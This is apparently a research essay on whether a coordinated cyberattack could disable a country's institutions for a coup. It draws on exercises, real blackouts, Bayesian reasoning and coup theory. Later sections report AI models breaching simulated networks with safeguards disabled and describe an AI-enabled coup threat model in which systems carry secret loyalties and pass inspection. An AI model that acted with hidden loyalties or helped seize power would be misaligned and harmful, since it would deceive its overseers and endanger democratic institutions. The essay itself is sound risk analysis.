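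CISA's teams moved whenever they found an opening, whereas simultaneous attackers would have to be ready in every place at a particular hour. Access gained in March may be gone by June because someone has changed a password or replaced a computer. In the 2024 case, the team had access to several administrators' workstations for weeks, then lost it without learning why. Attackers with a fixed date would have to keep replacing lost access without being noticed.

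Eligible Receiver comes closest to a simultaneous attack, since a few dozen people attacked several military commands in the same week. But those commands belonged to one department and shared networks, so they were easier to attack together than a bank, a telephone company and a parliament would be.

CISA could gather some of the missing evidence by using its power to test federal agencies without notice. It could choose twenty agencies at random, give one team six months to break into their networks, and set the hour of the test in advance. At that hour the team would try to send a harmless signal from a chosen system in each agency, and CISA would count how many signals arrived. CISA would also need to record which agencies detected the team and whether they warned the others.

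## How well exercises have foretold real crises

CISA's red teams stop before they damage a service, so their tests cannot show how long an outage would last or how far it would spread. Real crises can show this, and several have followed exercises with similar scenarios. The two best-documented cases are a hurricane and a pandemic.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary agencies spent a week on Hurricane Pam, an exercise in which a slow Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. A US Senate committee compared the exercise with Katrina in the "Hurricane Pam" chapter of its 2006 report on the disaster.

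Much of the Hurricane Pam scenario came true in Katrina. The planners expected widespread flooding, hundreds of thousands of displaced people, hospitals with failing generators and rescue workers who were victims themselves. They greatly overestimated the deaths, predicting 67,000 when Katrina killed fewer than 2,000. According to *Hurricane Pam Exercise*, a page hosted by the University of Southern California, they also did not anticipate that the levees, the banks that protect the city, would fail. This matters because a broken levee can keep letting water in after the storm surge has passed.

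The exercise itself contributed little to the accurate parts of the scenario. The planners based their script on good research, and the script was roughly as accurate as that research. A funding proposal from August 2001 had already described up to 17 feet of water, hundreds of thousands of trapped people and hospital generators running out of fuel.

At a follow-up workshop in late July 2005, the participants worked out for themselves that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. The city's emergency chief told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The participants judged that transport planning was less than 10 percent complete. When Katrina struck a month later, no level of government had arranged the buses.

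This warning proved accurate partly because nobody acted on it in time. If agencies had found the drivers, the exercise would have been more useful and the predicted shortage would not have happened. A list of exercises that foretold disasters therefore overrepresents warnings that officials ignored, because the ones they heeded are much harder to find.

The Pam exercise improved some of the response. Rescuers took people to the nearest high ground, as the plan suggested, and medical staff screened some of them at centres that the planners had designed. But many people then waited for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further. The state, which already had evacuation plans, had cut evacuation before landfall and five other subjects from the exercise after FEMA called the full proposal too costly. FEMA later postponed a session because it could not find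 $15,000 for travel.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403* records the committee's reasoning that a country that could not manage a hurricane it could track should doubt its readiness for an attack that is harder to detect. This reasoning is fair for the first hours, when a warning is most valuable. It applies less well to recovery, because a hurricane destroys homes, roads and power lines across a region, while a cyberattack may leave them intact.

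### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Four months later, China reported the first cases of Covid-19.

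HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identified several problems that soon appeared in the COVID-19 pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no authority to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them. HHS and FEMA sent separate briefings to the White House, causing confusion about which were official. States did not know whom to ask for supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

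These findings are better evidence than the scripted death toll, because HHS's legal powers and the capacity of American factories did not depend on the script. The exercise gave dozens of agencies a reason to examine those powers and that capacity.

The exercise was less helpful on testing for the virus. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* lists a shortage of diagnostic tests among the problems pandemic exercises did not anticipate. But a Hartford Courant article about the exercise papers, published in Government Technology, describes a scenario in which officials do not know how many people have the virus because they have done too little testing. HHS also named diagnostics among the supplies that would be scarce.

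Both accounts can be right, because the planners foresaw a shortage but apparently not its cause. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to health departments around the country, and within days laboratories reported that the kits did not work. The CDC had insisted that laboratories use only its test, and regulators did not authorise some of the alternatives until 29 February. This was a common-mode failure, in which one faulty product held up testing in many places at once. Planners can easily include a shortage of tests in an exercise, but it is much harder to guess that the agency in charge will distribute faulty ones.

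The choice of influenza may have misled people too. In the scenario, officials had a partly effective stockpiled vaccine and antiviral drugs that worked, but they had neither at the start of Covid-19. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that years of influenza exercises may have shaped what decision-makers expected. According to Scientific American, no exercise explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency.

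Colorado was among the 12 states that took part in Crimson Contagion. Yet Scott Bookman, who led the state's Covid-19 response, said its plans did not allow for the possibility that "we’re all going to get hit at once" without federal support (Insurance Journal, 2020). The exercise's organisers had simulated the states that did not take part, so Colorado did not have to compete with 49 real governments for the same masks. Utilities that count on borrowing crews or transformers from their neighbours could likewise fail to plan for an attack that hits them all at once.

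### Why remembered matches are weak evidence

Journalists wrote about Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed it. Scientific American counts dozens of pandemic simulations and evaluations over two decades, and most were not followed by the event they simulated. Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005) simulated smallpox attacks, and Clade X (2018) simulated an attack with a virus engineered in a laboratory. None of those attacks has happened, and few people would write an article about an exercise because its scenario didn't occur. Event 201, in October 2019, did use a coronavirus, but in its scenario the virus came from Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months.

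The organisers had not offered a forecast, so they were not necessarily wrong. The mistake is looking back, picking the one exercise that resembles a crisis, and treating it as typical. A fair test would include every exercise in the period and count the misses as well.

*Simulation exercises and after action reviews* examines many reports on health exercises and real emergencies from 2016 to 2019. The main difficulties it found included poor command coordination and inadequate infection-control supplies, both of which recurred in the Covid-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that the difficulties are common, but weaker evidence that exercises can be used to predict a particular crisis, because the findings are so general.

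Suppose that confusion over roles occurs in 95 percent of exercises and 95 percent of real crises. An exercise and a crisis picked at random will then both feature it about 90 percent of the time, even if one concerns smallpox and the other an earthquake. A more specific prediction, such as the shortage of bus drivers in New Orleans, is much less likely to match by chance.

Numerical estimates, such as those GridEx executives could give for an outage, are specific enough to test fairly, as long as someone also checks the estimates from forgotten exercises.

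### Four real tests of the electricity scenarios

Scripted cyber exercises usually involve long outages. The GridEx VII scenario jumped ahead to "one month later", and in the 2016 Liberty Eclipse tabletop scenario some people went without basic services for up to three weeks. There have been few real cyberattacks on electricity to compare with these, so large accidental blackouts are also useful. They show how a grid fails and recovers, though without an attacker trying to stop the engineers.

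The figures for the 2003 North American blackout come from the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated it, and those for Ukraine come from a 2016 analysis by E-ISAC and the SANS Institute. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) counts 55 million people without supply, while *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha) gives 60 million. The Polish cases come from *Energy Sector Incident Report* and *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), both by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team.

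| Event | Affected | Time to restore | Why recovery was quick or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 (accident) | About 50 million people | Up to 96 hours in parts of the US; over a week of rotating cuts in parts of Ontario | Hundreds of generating units had shut down, and some nuclear units took days to return |
| Ukraine, December 2015 (attack) | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Staff went to substations and closed switches by hand |
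| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 (accident) | 55 to 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Hydro and gas plants and links to neighbours helped; failed restarts delayed Portugal |
| Poland, December 2025 (attack) | No reported loss of power or heat to customers | One turbine stopped for a short time | Farms kept generating, software blocked one attack and plant operators reacted promptly |

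A customer in the Ukrainian figure is usually a household or business, so the number of people affected was higher. The Iberian times are for restoring the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that crosses each country. Some homes got power back much sooner and others later, and Pastucha gives a range of six to 24 hours.

Even with these differences, the accidents affected far more people than the attacks. Counting four people per customer, the Iberian blackout cut off more than 50 times as many people as the Ukrainian attack. None of the four events lasted a month. However, some GridEx planners have imagined large numbers of transformers being destroyed. Neither accident caused that kind of damage, so these recovery times do not apply to it.

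### How the blackouts spread

In 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without its operators realising. Over about the next two hours several lines failed, partly because they sagged into trees, and the operators did not understand how weak their grid had become. The final cascade then crossed several states and Ontario within minutes. The problem spread because operators could not see it while it was still local, so GridEx VII's planners had good reason to start their scenario with a loss of data.

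The Iberian grid collapsed even faster. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, Spain's lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds after the first of three major losses of generation in Spain. Automatic systems cut off some customers to rebalance the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage.

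The blackout spread within 24 seconds, which left no time for people to confer, so the slow coordination that Cyber Storm players repeatedly reported would not have affected how far it spread. Slow coordination could still have affected preparation and recovery, the stages that exercises rehearse best.

The cause of the blackout would also have been hard to script. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind. About half an hour beforehand, operators noticed unusual swings in power and voltage across the grid. They reconnected lines and reduced exports, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage, as Bialek explains. Protection systems then began to disconnect generators, which raised the voltage further. In a scripted exercise, an evaluator would probably have marked the operators' actions as correct, because they followed an agreed procedure.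 A simulator might have revealed the danger, but only if it modelled the generators accurately.

The power cut soon affected other sectors, much as the planners of cross-sector exercises assume. Pastucha reports that trains stopped, payment systems were paralysed and network traffic fell by 83 percent. But Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that hospitals were working properly, and the streets of Madrid remained calm, according to L'Orient Today's *Electricity largely restored in Spain and Portugal after massive outage*. The rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance. A scenario in which every dependent service fails would have overstated the damage from this blackout, which was one of the largest in European history.

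### Ukraine and Poland

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened switches at substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. They also disabled some of the equipment staff used for remote control, and flooded a call centre with calls to stop customers reporting problems. The attack is strong evidence that attackers can cut power at several companies on the same afternoon.

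The distributors' staff restored supply within hours because the switches still worked and staff were used to operating them by hand. The companies ran with limited remote control for much longer. A more automated utility with fewer field staff might have taken longer to restore supply. The outage would also have lasted longer if the attack had damaged equipment that crews could not easily replace.

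The Polish attack ten years later involved many more sites. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their purpose was purely destructive. Yet the farms only lost contact with the local grid operators and kept generating electricity.

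The attackers had enough access to threaten generation at the farms, according to CERT Polska, but analyses indicated that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the large heating plant, where suspicious activity had begun in March, security software detected the destructive program and blocked it. The attackers therefore gained access to many sites and coordinated the date of their attack, but caused almost none of the disruption that exercise writers would have scripted.

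Many of the farms had the same weaknesses because they used similar equipment with similar settings, and this helped the attackers. Some control computers escaped damage because their settings were different. Similarly, at the fuelling station in Locked Shields, one attack plan produced very different results after the defenders changed their systems.

CERT Polska revealed the most disruptive part of the campaign only in August 2026. The attackers had shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators responded quickly and nobody lost heating, but investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it. Participants in the Liberty Eclipse exercise also had trouble explaining why their devices had stopped, but the Polish operators recovered long before anyone knew the cause.

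The disruption of water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities in July 2026 was about as widespread as the attack on the Polish farms, and it also hit small sites, mostly of one kind. Jones (2026) reported in *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* that by October, attacks on key industrial sites were testing American resilience. These cases make it harder to dismiss attacks on dozens of small organisations as imaginary, but they do not resemble a scenario in which electricity, banks and telephones all fail across a country on the same day.

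### Why real attacks have been smaller than the scenarios

The simplest explanation is that large attacks are hard. Sites differ, security software catches some intruders, and staff can run many things by hand. An attacker who overcomes all this at thirty small wind farms may still not affect the grid, because other power stations have spare capacity.

Officials have reasons to doubt that the record is so reassuring. A state might be able to cause a national blackout but hold back because it fears retaliation or wants to keep its access for a war. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had been in some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently in preparation for a future crisis. Counts of outages don't include such access. The public record is also incomplete, since the attack on the smaller Polish plant was not made public for more than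 seven months. The acting head of CISA considers major disruptions inevitable (Geller 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*).

The absence of a disaster so far is also weaker statistical evidence than it may seem. In the eleven years since the Ukrainian attack, no publicly known cyberattack has blacked out a whole country. If the chance had been the same every year, and as high as 24 percent, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of eleven quiet years:

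> (1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

The record rules out a very high annual rate but not a moderate one. It also doesn't separate how often someone tries from how often an attempt works, so a low number of blackouts could mean that attempts usually fail or that almost nobody has tried.

Restraint is a good explanation for the small number of attempts, but a less convincing one for what happened once attackers had decided to cause damage. In Poland, attackers tried to destroy computers at a large heating plant in midwinter and failed. In Ukraine, where Russia has bombed power stations since 2022 and had little reason to spare the grid, missiles and drones have caused the longest blackouts. This suggests hacking is a less reliable way to keep the power off, although a commander with plenty of missiles may see no need to use up valuable access to a network.

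The evidence therefore suggests that long, national outages are difficult to cause by cyberattack alone, but it is not strong enough to justify ignoring hidden preparation. The record is also mostly about states. A small group would have fewer people and less money, but the threat of later punishment might not deter it if it hoped to take power the same day.

### Which findings have held up

Real crises have confirmed that a power cut spreads to telephones, transport and payments, that operators without reliable data can let a local fault grow, and that testing black-start plants is valuable. According to ENTSO-E (2025), Portugal's two black-start plants both failed at first, and neither succeeded until 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the blackout began. In over half of the simulated American drills that NERC collected, operators restored power to a nuclear station within two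 hours. The tasks are different, but a simulation in which the first generator always starts will be too optimistic.

The Iberian recovery also shows how much restoring power depends on outside help. FAU (2025), from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, credits the recovery to hydro and gas plants and the connections to France and Morocco, and reports that supply was almost fully restored by 07:00 the next morning. Portugal's recovery sped up after engineers re-energised a line from Spain at 18:36. The crews on Plum Island had no large neighbouring grid to draw on, so their week of work is a better guide to recovery in an isolated region than in one whose neighbours still have power.

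GridEx VI participants seem to have overstated the effect of losing communications when they said it would "essentially halt" restoration. Most of Spain and Portugal lost mobile and internet service during the blackout, yet engineers rebuilt both transmission grids within about 16 hours, perhaps using the grid operators' own communications networks. ENTSO-E's panel still included communication among its recommendations on restoration, so the problem the participants identified seems to be real.

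The four cases are also evidence against expecting an outage to last a month, as scripted, if the equipment survives. They are much weaker evidence about an attack that destroys many large transformers, because none of the accidents or attacks did that.

Several other findings remain untested. On Plum Island, the red team kept attacking while crews restored the power, and could undo days of work. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers did not prevent staff from closing the switches, and the Iberian blackout involved no attacker. None of these real crises combined a blackout with simultaneous attacks on banks, telephone companies and the government. In Iberia, those services lost their outside power but their computers were undamaged, so many could resume work when the electricity came back.

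## What the exercises add to an estimate of a seizure-day attack

No real crisis has resembled a seizure-day attack, so anyone estimating the chance of one has to work from evidence about its parts. Exercises supply some of that evidence, which the table sorts by whether people observed a result, discussed what would happen or assumed an outcome.

| What the attack needs | Observed | Discussed | Assumed |
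|---|---|---|---|
| Access to many systems | CISA's red teams broke into single organisations | Very little | Attackers are already inside many companies (GridEx, Cyber Storm) |
| An effect at the chosen hour | All the fuel spilled at 4 of 19 identical stations (Locked Shields) | How operators would manage without data links (GridEx) | Substations fail on schedule (GridEx) |
| Spread across sectors | Almost nothing | Local staff predicted which services would stop (Jack Voltaic) | Deliveries fail, then payments (Cyber Storm) |
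| Duration beyond the response | Crews supplied one building by the end of a week of attacks (Plum Island) | What would slow restoration (GridEx) | The crisis lasts a month (GridEx VII) |
| A political result | Nothing | Whether to retaliate against a foreign attacker (RAND, CSIS) | Leaders can meet, and the army is on their side |

The observed results mostly concern single organisations and test networks. They provide the least evidence about spread and the political result, and more tests of access cannot provide that evidence.

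The observations also come from separate tests, none of which followed one team from an unaided break-in to a lasting outage.

### How much a finding should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an exercise should change someone's mind. Call a seizure-day attack "feasible" if a small group that seriously tried could disable most of a country's national institutions for a day. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent probability that this is so, an invented figure equal to odds of 1 to 19. A new finding changes the odds as follows:

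> odds after = odds before × P(finding | feasible) / P(finding | not feasible)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is exactly 1 for a scripted outage, because the planners would have written the outage into the scenario whether or not a real group could cause it. The estimate therefore stays at 5 percent, no matter how many people took part or how alarming the scenario was.

A finding that is twice as likely if the attack is feasible as if it is not raises the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 percent. A finding that is half as likely if the attack is feasible lowers the probability to about 2.6 percent.

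The hard part is judging whether an exercise would have found the same thing in a country where the attack is not feasible. An exercise there could also find slow information sharing, for example, because lawyers would still want to check a company's report before it went to the government, and security clearances would still cause delays. If 95 percent of exercises would find slow sharing in a vulnerable country and 80 percent in a safe one (also invented figures), the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the estimate rises from 5 percent to 5.9 percent.

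Repeated findings are easy to overcount. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 30 percent. But if all three reflect the same underlying fact, the estimate should rise only to 9.5 percent. Most of Cyber Storm's findings on coordination come from one organiser that has pursued similar objectives for twenty years, so together they deserve only a little more weight than a single finding.

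Exercises with likelihood ratios this close to 1 cannot settle a serious disagreement. If a sceptic starts with a probability of 1 percent and an alarmed official with 30 percent, a finding with a ratio of 2 raises these to about 2 percent and 46 percent. Both have updated correctly but still disagree about whether the danger is remote.

### The arithmetic of simultaneous failure

A second calculation shows why attacking many institutions differs from attacking one. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that plotters need to disable eight institutions at a chosen hour, that they have a 70 percent chance of disabling each one, and that the outcomes are independent:

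> P(all eight fail) = 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

The chance that at least six fail is much higher, at about 55 percent, so the danger depends heavily on how many institutions a government needs in order to respond. If one surviving institution could organise the resistance, the plotters would need all eight to fail, which probably won't happen, but six failures would be enough if the resistance needed three institutions.

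Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all eight share a weakness that lets one attack disable them together. If there is no such weakness, the plotters have to attack them separately as before:

> P(all eight fail) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.34

The shared weakness raises the chance that all eight institutions fail mainly by making them fail together, and little of the increase comes from each institution's own risk rising from 70 to 79 percent. If the chance of success in a separate attack falls to 57 percent, each institution's overall risk returns to 70 percent, but all eight still fail about 31 percent of the time.

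Plotters also have to avoid discovery before the day. If each of the eight intrusions has a 10 percent chance of discovery, and any discovery stops the whole plan, they reach the day undiscovered 43 percent of the time.

| Assumptions (all invented) | All eight fail | At least six fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent each, independent | 6% | 55% |
| The same, with a 30 percent chance of a shared weakness | 34% | 69% |
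| The same, with a 10 percent risk of discovery at each institution | 15% | 30% |

These are chances of causing disruption at one moment. The plotters would still have to make it last and turn it into power.

Exercises inform some of these inputs much better than others. Red-team tests are relevant to the 70 percent figure, because an attacker has to get in before disabling anything, and to the 10 percent figure, because they record whether defenders noticed. But they don't show whether discovery by one victim would stop the plan elsewhere. In the 2024 Cyber Storm, some organisations adjusted their response after hearing about incidents at others. This suggests that a warning can spread, but it doesn't show how often one would arrive in time.

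Exercises provide almost no support for the 30 percent figure. In its 2026 pair of tests, CISA found the same safeguard missing at both organisations, but this does not show that one weakness would disable both. No exercise has measured how many institutions a government can lose before it stops functioning, and whether the 6 percent or the 55 percent matters depends on that number.

### Arguments for and against feasibility

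People who think a seizure-day attack is feasible can cite several facts that do not depend on an exercise's script. Companies in different sectors rely on the same cloud providers, and many had not studied what help their contracts entitled them to. Players in 2006 were slow to recognise that separate incidents belonged to one attack. Electricity crews need telecommunications to restore power, and telephone networks need power.

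A power outage that disables telephones could delay both recognition of an attack and repair of the grid, so a government might face a much longer crisis than if each problem occurred alone.

Shared dependencies probably have the highest likelihood ratio of the three. If a country's institutions shared no components or suppliers, a small group would be unlikely to succeed, because it would have to defeat each institution separately. Slow recognition is weaker evidence, because simultaneous failures would be easier to recognize as connected.

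Sceptics can reply that exercise planners usually give the attackers the resources of a state. The attackers were a hostile state in GridEx VIII, two hostile states in Cyber Storm 2020 and China in the congressional war game. Even if those scenarios were realistic, they would not show what twenty plotters could do.

The scenarios also include physical attacks. In GridEx, drone attacks and damage to substations account for much of the expected repair time. A group without drones or explosives would need some other way to keep the power off. The planners also nearly always specify the attack's effects themselves.

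These objections bring the likelihood ratio of scripted findings back towards 1, but they are not evidence that the attack would fail. Sceptics need observed results for that. Thirteen of the 19 Locked Shields teams prevented any fuel spill, and staff at a water utility isolated a red team's first computers within 20 minutes. Both results are somewhat more likely in a country that could withstand the attack, though the Locked Shields teams had warning and the water utility is a single case.

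### Speed, intensity and control

Scripts also tend to give attackers advantages that may be hard to combine in practice. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that cyber operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity covers both how badly each target is harmed and how many targets there are. Control is how far the attackers can direct the systems they enter and the effects they produce.

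According to his theory, improving one of these tends to make the other two worse, because hackers depend on secretly exploiting systems that others built. They need time to study an unfamiliar system, and if they rush, they are more likely to make mistakes or cause unintended effects. If they spread to more targets, they have less time for each and are more likely to be discovered.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. He chose the conflict because a leading cyber power was attacking a much weaker opponent, so the constraints should have been least visible there. He concluded that the constraints still limited the operations.

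A seizure-day attack would need high intensity and good control, since it has to disable many institutions at the same time without disabling the plotters' own communications. The theory does not rule this out, because plotters could give up speed and prepare for years, but they would have to keep the secret throughout. Plotters who wanted to exploit a sudden opportunity, such as a disputed election or a president's illness, might not have the time. Few goals are more important or urgent than taking over a government, and Maschmeyer (2022) writes in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

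Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher at Columbia University, accepts that the trade-off exists but thinks Maschmeyer overestimates how much it limits attackers. His main objection, in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), is that one operation can reach many targets. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through a single software supplier. The supplier is an example of the shared weakness in the earlier calculation, which lets attackers add targets without starting again at each one.

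The SolarWinds breach also shows that attackers can have much work left after they gain access. The intruders exploited a little over a hundred of the 18,000 organisations they had access to. This is not a success rate, because they were spies and may have had no interest in the others. But it is a reason not to assume that an attacker could disable every potential victim.

Healey suggests that if nobody had discovered the same intruders, they could have used existing tools to restart every infected system at a set time. That would have affected thousands of organisations at once, but most computers recover from a restart within minutes. It fits a pattern Healey described in 2013, when he wrote that cyber incidents had been either widespread but fleeting or persistent but narrow, whereas a seizure-day attack has to be both widespread and persistent.

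Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable. A Chinese campaign against more than 30,000 email servers largely ignored secrecy to act quickly and on a large scale. Plotters could do the same on the day of the seizure, but not while preparing for it.

Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about AI. According to Healey, Maschmeyer accepts that AI could help attackers control large operations but expects better detection to offset this. Healey replies that new technology has often favoured attackers, and that only a few rich organisations can afford AI-driven defences. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a position closer to Healey's in September 2026, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

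### AI models on simulated networks

AI models can now do some of the work of skilled hackers. This weakens the usual reason for assuming that only a state could attack many institutions at once, which is that only a state can employ hundreds of such hackers for years. The best evidence of the models' abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are closed simulated networks built for practising attacks.

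| Simulated network | Defences | Best result | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company) | Weak, with no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts | May |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Weak, with no active defenders | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts | May |
| Zero Energy (company) | Hardened, with automatic protection but no staff | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts | December |

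AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the models began with network access on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. No model had completed the industrial range before. Zero Energy is much harder because its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from the American company OpenAI found ways in without human help, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

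Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. At that price, attempts on eight similar networks would cost about $1,300, so computing costs would not stop a small group.

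The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for its success rate on this network. Because every run attacked the same simulated company, the results cannot be used to estimate its success rate across different organisations.

The test also left out some of the most important defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that no person or AI system was there to respond to alerts. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. The goal was to gain control of computers, not to stop a service, so the result is evidence about gaining access but provides little evidence about causing an effect at a chosen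 hour.

Other tests come closer to physical effects. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that researchers at the consultancy Booz Allen put AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes. This is good evidence that unfamiliar machinery is a smaller obstacle to AI than many people assumed, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a real plant, where operators might see the equipment move and take over by hand.

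The security company Frenos tested only planning, in 2,520 attempts to construct complete attack plans against industrial systems. It gave ten models information about possible targets. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered advanced succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). A group's chances could therefore depend heavily on which model it could obtain.

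Models that anyone can download are particularly relevant to small groups, because the developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw them. The best one in the Frenos test succeeded 36 percent of the time. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the most advanced ones in AISI's tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. AISI warns that these findings do not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in the advanced models' capabilities. If they do, a small group could achieve something like the Zero Energy result without an AI company's permission.

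A group can also improve its results by spending more on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and the industrial range. Each tenfold increase in computing improved results by a roughly similar amount, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

Criminals already use AI tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, partly because capable open models are cheap. The agency said the weaknesses involved were all familiar. It warned in November that AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure could come within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

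Together, these results considerably weaken the assumption that only a state could attempt a seizure-day attack. An estimate that assumes small groups lack the skill to enter many company networks is out of date. AI might also make failures more correlated, since copies of one model could look for the same weakness everywhere at once.

A state has other advantages that the tests do not cover. It can rehearse on copies of real equipment, recruit insiders and protect its hackers from arrest. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and none of the tests required a model to keep access to many defended organisations until a set date. AI has therefore changed the estimate for access most, changed the estimate for timed effects somewhat, and barely changed the evidence on how long an outage would last. Defenders can also use AI.

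### Communication and expectations in a coup

Even a successful outage helps plotters only if people with weapons and authority then obey them. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. His research drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

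Suppose ten garrison commanders all want to avoid being on the losing side. Each is safest doing what they expect the other nine to do, so either joining the coup or staying loyal can become the stable outcome, whatever the commanders privately think of the government. The plotters therefore have to persuade the commanders that the coup has already succeeded, while the government has to persuade them that it hasn't.

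Singh found that a coup's success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and make victory look inevitable. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers often can't tell whether a coup is going well, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Communication between the security forces can therefore decide the result.

Mitchell Sutton, an independent strategic analyst, reviewed the book for Australian Outlook and considered its data consistently high in quality. The correlation still needs careful interpretation, because having more troops may make it easier for plotters both to look like winners and to win. The data also end in 2000, before smartphones and before most governments depended on the internet.

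The theory implies that an outage would hurt the plotters as well as the government, because neither could tell the army whether the president was still in charge. Who gains depends on what commanders do when they hear from neither side. If most stay in their barracks, the outage helps plotters who already have enough troops in the capital but hurts those who need distant units to join them.

Both sides used the same networks during Turkey's failed coup of July 2016. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and made a presenter read their statement, while some officers coordinated in a WhatsApp group. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private television channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. An outage might have blocked his appeal, but it would also have cut off the plotters' broadcast and the officers' group. One case isn't enough to tell which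 loss would have mattered more.

The plotters would ideally cause an outage that silenced the government but left their own channels working. Maschmeyer's theory suggests they would find it hard to combine the precise control this requires with a large-scale attack. They could coordinate with their own radios, but these would not reach a public whose televisions and telephones had stopped working.

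Maschmeyer's later paper, *A new and better quiet option?* (2023), distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulation, erosion and overthrow. It concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion, the gradual weakening of an opponent. This is a serious objection to the idea that hacking alone could topple a government, but it is less decisive against plotters who also have armed supporters and need only a few hours of confusion.

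### AI-enabled coups

Since 2025 some researchers have argued that AI could remove the need to win over those supporters. The best-known work is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation. It argues that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, take power in an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, as they write in a forum summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*. These people can refuse. The authors identify three ways in which advanced AI could change this:

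- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, including military robots that appear safe when others inspect them.
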